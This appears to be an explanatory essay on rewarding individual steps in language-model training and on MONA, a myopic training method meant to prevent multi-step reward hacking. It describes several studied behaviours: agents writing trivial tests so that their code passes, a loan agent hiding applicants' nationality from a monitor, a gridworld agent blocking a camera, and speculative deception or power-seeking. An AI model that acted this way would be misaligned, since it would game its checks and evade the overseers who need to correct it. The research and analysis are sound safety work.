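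We could treat opening the lock as a single reward at the last step, so that the total is a sum again, but the state would then have to record every switch, and *C* would be about a million. Language models have the same problem because their state is usually the whole text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that choose one word fragment at a time, coverage of steps is essentially as demanding as coverage of whole trajectories. Outcome training can still work well if the model starts out fairly competent. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time succeeds in 12% of its attempts, which gives it plenty of successes to learn from.

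### Scoring a step by its progress

Sampling continuations from a step estimates its action value, Q^μ, where μ is the policy that completes the task. Jia and colleagues prove that a model that maximises the sum of these values can learn the wrong policy. Suppose a student can use a standard method that works 80% of the time, or an elegant one that always works if the next line is right. The policy μ gets that line right only 20% of the time. Choosing the standard method scores 0.8 and carrying it out scores another 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The elegant method scores 0.2 and then 1, for a total of 1.2. A model that maximises the total chooses the standard method, because the total includes that method's 80% chance of success twice.

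Scoring each step by the change in the chance of success avoids this. If the chance at the start is *v*, the standard method totals (0.8 − *v*) + 0 and the elegant one (0.2 − *v*) + 0.8, which is higher by 0.2. Each step's score is its advantage under μ, so by the performance difference lemma, a model that maximises the expected sum of these scores also maximises its chance of success, whatever policy μ is. A model that looks only one step ahead still chooses the standard method under either score.

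Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built step scores of this kind and added them to the reward for a correct final answer. They call μ the prover. In theory any prover leads to the same best policy, but a poor choice teaches the model nothing on the way there:

- If the prover is the model in training, the scores add nothing, because standard training on outcomes already weights steps by the model's own advantages.
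- A very weak prover fails from everywhere, so every step scores about 0.
- A very strong prover succeeds from everywhere. It gives about 0 both to a useful step and to one that only restates the question.

One way to make a stronger prover is to let the model try *K* times and keep the best attempt. If *q* is the chance of success in one try, the chance in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose one step leaves the model with a 5% chance and another with a 20% chance. The gap is 15 percentage points for one try, 40 for four, 19 for 32 and less than 1 for 100. A good prover therefore separates the model's options clearly, but it also has to rank them in roughly the same order as the model's own chances of success. Otherwise, it rewards steps that the model can't follow up.

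The experiments used Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. When the models searched for solutions step by step, using progress scores made them over 8% more accurate than using a reward model trained on results to pick the best complete solution. A prover given four tries worked better than one given two or 32. The 27-billion model searched better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself as its prover. In reinforcement learning, progress scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy about six times faster. Earlier automatic step scores had gained only 1–2%. But when Setlur and colleagues rewarded action values from a strong prover instead of progress, the models learned to rephrase the question repeatedly without solving it, because each rephrasing kept the prover's chance of success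 high.

### Step-level credit for agents

An agent that operates a phone or searches the web takes many steps that can't be checked with logic. Three studies from 2026 scored these steps in different ways, and all three kept the outcome in the reward.

Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, had a language model extract milestones from successful attempts at phone tasks, such as "Search button clicked". A step earns a bonus if its description closely matches the next milestone. Failed attempts also earn partial credit for the milestones they reached, and the bonuses shrink during training until the outcome dominates the reward. Zheng and colleagues warn that a model scoring every step directly could reward taps that worked but achieved nothing. On AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks, the larger of their two agents succeeded 36.2% of the time when trained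 with direct scoring, 39.7% with outcome rewards and 44.0% with milestone rewards. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 9.5% with outcome rewards, 14.3% without training and 19.0% with milestone rewards. Those percentages match two, three and four successes out of 21 tasks, so they are weak evidence about long tasks.

Liu and colleagues scored each step of a web search agent by how close the items it found were to the answer. For each training question, they built a graph of related people, places and things, and gave a step 2^(−d) points for each newly found item that was *d* links from the answer. If the question asks where the director of *Inception* was born, finding Christopher Nolan earns half a point, because Nolan is one link from London. Finding "science fiction" earns much less. The agent earns the same points again when it first uses an item in its reasoning.

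The second reward was essential. On three of four tests, an agent rewarded only for finding items did worse than one trained on outcomes alone, so getting closer to the answer was not enough if the agent then ignored what it had found. The weight on step scores also mattered. At the best setting, step scores could raise or lower the outcome signal by at most half, so they never reversed it. When that weight was doubled, the agent did worse on two tests than one trained on outcomes alone.

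*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives step scores entirely from outcomes. When several attempts pass through the same state, an earlier method called GiGPO compares what happened after each. *AdaStep* shows how this can produce misleading scores. In a shopping task, two attempts correctly clicked on the requested flavour. One finished in 8 steps, while the other wandered and finished in 23, so GiGPO scored the same click at 3.33 in the first and −1.51 in the second. In a household task that required a cooled pot, washing the pot was useless, but it scored 4.13 in the one attempt that later succeeded.

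*AdaStep* multiplies each comparison by the share of the variation in results that comes from the choice of action:

w = variance between actions / (variance between actions + average variance within each action).

Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an action that leads to success 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time. The variance between actions is 0.09 and the average variance within them is 0.16, so *w* is 0.36. Even though the actions differ this much, most of the variation comes from what happens later. With the new weights, the two clicks scored 1.07 and 0.35. Washing the pot still scored 0.86 in the successful attempt, so the weighting reduces false credit but does not eliminate it.

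| Study | Model and test | Outcome rewards only | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, phone tasks | 39.7% | 44.0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, hard web research | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, hard web research | 14.9% | 42.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, household tasks | 80.5% | 97.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, online shopping | 66.1% | 82.4% |

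### When nobody can check the result

In these experiments, rewarding individual steps led to good outcomes when the step scores tracked the chance of eventual success, but not when they measured something that usually accompanies success, such as a tap that works or a relevant search result. Researchers could tell the two cases apart because every task had a checkable result. They also relied on this check for the sampled continuations and the milestones, and kept it in the reward to limit the damage from a bad step score.

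Mathematics is especially well suited to outcome feedback. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step usually makes a right answer less likely, so rewarding right answers also encourages sound steps. In other domains, a bad step can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction. They recommend outcome feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely, and step feedback otherwise.

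But step feedback is also harder to get right without such a measure. Suppose a model drafts a reading programme for a school. Sampling thirty continuations from its second paragraph produces thirty programmes, but none shows whether the children would read better. Neither Liu and colleagues' graph nor Wang and colleagues' comparison would work here, because there is no answer to measure distance from and there are no successes to count. Someone has to judge the paragraph by predicting its effects. If the prediction is wrong, there is no final score to correct it, and a model trained on such judgments learns the error.

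## Step-by-step training against an overseer who can be misled

An overseer's mistakes do more damage if the agent has a reason to cause them. Suppose a robot first chooses the light bulbs for a room and then cleans it. The overseer rates each step by looking at the room and takes off a point for slow work.

| Bulbs | Rating for the bulbs | Rating if it then cleans thoroughly | Rating if it then sweeps quickly |
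|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Dim | 4 | 9 | 10 |

In dim light, the overseer can't see the dirt that a quick sweep leaves behind. A robot that maximises the sum of its ratings installs dim bulbs and sweeps quickly, because this earns a total of 14, while cleaning thoroughly under bright bulbs would earn 13. A myopic robot installs bright bulbs because the overseer rates them 5 and dim bulbs 4, and it then has to clean thoroughly to get the higher rating. The overseer only has to like bright bulbs slightly better, and doesn't have to realise that dim bulbs could hide dirt.

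If the overseer slightly preferred dim bulbs, perhaps to save electricity, the myopic robot would install them for that reason and then come upon the trick by accident.

### Hacks in one step and in several

Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it single-step if one undesired action gets a high rating, as when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. The robot's trick is multi-step because it needs both dim bulbs and a quick sweep. The robot gets a reward of only 13 for dim bulbs with thorough cleaning, and 8 for bright bulbs with a quick sweep.

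Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can make the ratings of later steps unreliable, and a long strategy can lead to situations nobody has seen before. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it, which doesn't work for hacks they can't detect. Penalising an agent whenever a monitor catches it can backfire, because the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

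### What MONA changes

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the largest expected total of immediate and later rewards. MONA keeps the immediate reward but replaces the later ones with the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see at each step why the step is useful. The approval, r^A, must not depend on what happens after the action. Apart from that, the overseer can use almost any method to evaluate an action, including weeks of research. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer rates it, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead the overseer within that step.

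As in Bob's case, rating each step doesn't make training myopic if the agent still maximises the sum of the ratings. To isolate the effect of myopic training, Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent and an ordinary agent the same ratings in their main experiments. For the MONA agent, they split each recorded attempt into separate one-step tasks before updating the model.

### Which variables the agent has a reason to control

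Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper addresses the effect on incentives. Suppose we draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. The action affects the resulting state, which affects that state's ratings and the next state, and so on. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could get a higher score by controlling that variable directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed earlier that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action, through the variable, to a rating that counts towards the agent's score.

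In ordinary reinforcement learning, all later ratings count, so there is a chain through every later state and rating:

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j.

With MONA, only r_i^I and r_i^A count. The action can affect them through s_i, the state it immediately produces, but not through any later state or rating. The agent therefore has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. In the robot example, the bulbs still affect how clean the floor will look, but the later rating of the floor no longer counts when the robot chooses the bulbs.

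The theorem does not remove the agent's incentive to influence the current approval, since the agent gets a higher rating if it can make a bad action sound promising. The theorem also covers only what the training rewards, so a trained model could still carry out multi-step hacks for some other reason.

The diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval because we assume the overseer rates the action before seeing what happens. If the overseer waits to see, we have to add that arrow, and the incentive to control later events returns.

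### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of these tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. This setup resembles people relying on an AI system to help measure its own work.

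Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to higher measured rewards than MONA, but the resulting programs did badly on separate tests that the agent never saw. MONA agents did better on those tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinarily trained agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. MONA agents had also tried writing overly easy tests during training, but the training didn't reinforce this.

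Two features make this experiment less demanding than it sounds. Gemini was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues gave it room to improve by telling it to act as a bad programmer. Also, the agent received the same approval for trivial and thorough tests as long as they were correct, so the MONA agent's better tests probably came from habits it had before this training. A model that already tended to write trivial tests would have had little reason to change.

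### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the agent summarised an invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. A separate model monitored the summary and imposed a penalty for any reference to nationality. The agent earned 1 for a decision that matched the label in the data and lost 1 otherwise. The researchers had constructed the labels so that the applicant's finances predicted them 70% of the time and nationality predicted them every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most

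0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinarily trained agent scored much higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the original label, the ordinarily trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinarily trained agent had learned to pass on the nationality in a form that the monitor missed.

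In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality openly, but it still hid the information. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training, which made a hidden signal easier to learn. Removing the penalty therefore does not reliably keep an agent's reasoning visible.

To check whether the hack needed two coordinated steps, Farquhar and colleagues had an untrained copy of the model make the decisions using the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy scored nearly as well as the agent, so the agent was writing summaries that exploited how the model already made decisions. Later, the agent did much better than the copy because it had learned to read its own hidden signals, and only this later strategy was clearly multi-step.

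Another environment produced no clear result because ordinary training led to no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to bidding up to their limits, which is also how they bid under MONA.

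### Longer look-ahead and worse forecasts

In the camera gridworld described earlier, the agent can block a camera with one box and then push both boxes into a hole. The agent has 50 moves on a 4 × 4 grid, and each move lowers its reward by 0.01. Because the world is so small, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best choices for any planning horizon, so they varied the horizon from one move to the whole task. They also added random errors to the approval.

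With exact approval, the myopic agent pushed in a single box as intended, but agents that looked further ahead began to block the camera. With less accurate approval, agents with short horizons failed the task more often, and a longer horizon was needed to succeed. Even when the approval had large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well and never blocked the camera.

However, an overseer can't find this horizon by watching for a hack they can't recognise. The safe range also depended on the hack. In a version with semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and it could safely look further ahead when it needed more. In practice, the overseer wouldn't know how many steps the easiest hack takes, so they would have to choose a cautious limit.

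Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided the hack better than agents whose approval contained errors almost as large as the reward for a box.

The exact approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a good forecast gets worse, but not how an overseer could get one.

### When somebody plays out the future

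Farquhar and colleagues tried rating each loan summary by the decision it led to, which may seem more objective than asking an overseer to predict how useful the summary will be. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that no longer learns, and used the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent still optimised only one step, but it soon learned to write summaries that made the copy's decisions depend on nationality.

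The agent had an incentive to cooperate with the frozen model, though not with its own later self. The frozen model didn't have to learn anything for this to work, because the agent adapted its summaries to the way that model already made decisions. In the diagram, the frozen model's decision affected the approval, so the agent had a reason to control that decision. Farquhar and colleagues see the same danger in ratings given with hindsight.

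They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict how they would finish the task themselves | Gives no credit for plans they couldn't carry out |
| 2. Predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | May overrate an action that only looks useful |
| 3. Ask a better predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may count the reward from a hack without telling the overseer about the hack |
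| 4. Finish the task themselves, in a simulator or in reality, and use the resulting reward | The agent may steer them into completing a hack unknowingly |
| 5. Let the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. Let the agent finish the task in reality and calculate the approval from the final reward | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

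They used the second method for their main experiments. With the third, a more accurate forecast can be less safe. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary contains the applicant's nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the reward would be high.

Using a frozen model is close to the fourth method, except that a model takes the overseer's place. That method still prevents hacks that the person or model finishing the task is very unlikely to complete. The fifth method gives the agent much the same incentives as ordinary training if the simulator is perfect. With an imperfect simulator, the agent at least has no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.

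### Learning the approval

Nathan Heath began to test such methods in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), using agents trained by trial and error in the gridworld. The table's first two rows come from results that the original researchers had released, not from new training runs. The last row is Heath's best run with learned approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera | Behaved as intended | Failed the task |
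|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | Not reported |

Heath computed the learned approval using two simple models trained on recorded play. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to an intended solution, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. To train these models, somebody has to know which games contained a hack, and an overseer who can be misled may not know this.

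The pilot was also very small. The best run used 1,536 moves of training, or about 31 full-length games, compared with about a million moves in the original experiments. Most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the 0% hacking rate may have little to do with MONA. With a full training budget, the agent might learn the intended behaviour or start blocking the camera.

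### Does MONA only move the problem?

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic optimisation in a 2020 critique that Farquhar and colleagues cite. One objection is that such optimisation only moves the problem into the approval signal. In ordinary training, a developer can wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether sending it was a good idea. With MONA, the overseer has to predict the reply, and may need to understand the task better than the agent does.

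There is also a mathematical form of this objection. For any approval *d*, we can define the reward

R(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of d(s′, a′),

where the last term is zero at the end of the task. By Bellman's equation, *d* is then the best action value for *R*. A far-sighted agent that maximises *R* therefore chooses the same actions as a myopic agent that maximises *d*. If the two kinds of training can produce the same behaviour, it may seem that myopic training can't be any safer.

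But this reward differs from the ratings a far-sighted agent would normally add up. In the robot example, with γ = 1, installing bright bulbs earns 5 − 8 = −3, and installing dim ones earns 4 − 10 = −6. The best-rated cleaning then adds back 8 or 10, for totals of 5 and 4, so even a far-sighted robot installs bright bulbs. The formula subtracts the later ratings in advance, so the robot gains nothing by inflating them. The equivalence is correct, but it doesn't make ordinary training safe, because that training doesn't include the subtraction.

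A forecast can also mislead the overseer directly. Suppose an agent writes a series of letters asking the overseer to fund a project. To rate the first letter, the overseer imagines the rest, and a detailed forecast might contain arguments that would unfairly persuade them. A vaguer forecast would protect them from those arguments, but on another task, such as designing a bridge, it might be too vague to guide the agent. MONA therefore works best if the overseer can foresee what makes a plan useful without also foreseeing and falling for what makes it persuasive, and nobody has shown how often this is possible.

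### Good plans that nobody foresees

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts at first took its 37th move in the second game for a blunder, but after the game they recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who rated each move by its apparent usefulness would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would be very unlikely to produce such a move.

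They reply that Go is a special case because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward only approximates what people want, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that earns a high reward is a discovery or a hack. MONA gives up both kinds of strategy, although it can still improve on imitation.

People disagree about how much this loses. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, an essay about an earlier version of the idea, argues that advanced AI trained this way might be unable to do anything important. Its author assumes that such AI will learn much as a human brain does during its lifetime, and says the conclusion may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, except when developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust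 their monitor to catch them all.

### What can happen within one step

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the agent could have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but the myopic training did not.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are usually easier to detect, provided the overseer keeps each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Each step must also be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage before the next rating. They acknowledge that this could severely restrict very capable systems, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. An overseer who has to approve every line of a program may also find it harder to judge what the whole program does.

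A step that looks small from outside can involve a lot of thinking. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* considers an agent that thinks for hours, cut off from the outside world, before proposing a single action. Training the agent on the overseer's approval of that action rewards whatever thinking leads to a high rating, which could include planning, inventing new strategies and predicting how the overseer will judge each proposal. The essay concludes that the agent would learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but considers this much less dangerous than learning to escape human control.

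### Goals from elsewhere in training

A language model has usually had a lot of training before its training with the overseer begins. If it acquired a goal during that earlier training, it might pursue the goal over many steps even though MONA never rewards it for doing so. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* separates two ways an agent could come to seek power. In the first, it gains a little power by accident during training, earns a higher reward as a result, and gradually learns to seek more. The essay accepts that myopic training prevents this. In the second, the agent behaves well throughout training but turns against people later, because it learned a goal that nobody intended. The essay describes this as a massive unsolved problem that myopic training hardly helps with.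 Holden Karnofsky, whose version of the idea the essay examines, thinks this second danger is noticeably less likely than trouble from rewarding unintended results, so in his view myopic training would remove much of the risk.

Even an agent that cares only about its current reward might act to benefit other steps. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes an agent with two buttons. One gives it 1 point and ends the task. The other takes 1 point from it but gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. If every agent expects the next one to reason as it does, they might all press the second button and get 9 points each. By similar reasoning, an agent that isn't sure whether it is still in training might deceive its overseer. MONA's training would discourage pressing the second button, because pressing the first always earns 2 points more in the current episode. But it can correct such reasoning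 only if the reasoning affects what the agent does during training.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA can remove a bad habit that an agent already has. They took a gridworld agent that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA and exact approval. It stopped blocking the camera and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the training rewards, and doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. But approval could correct this habit because the agent showed it in every game, and it would never correct a goal that stayed hidden until after training.
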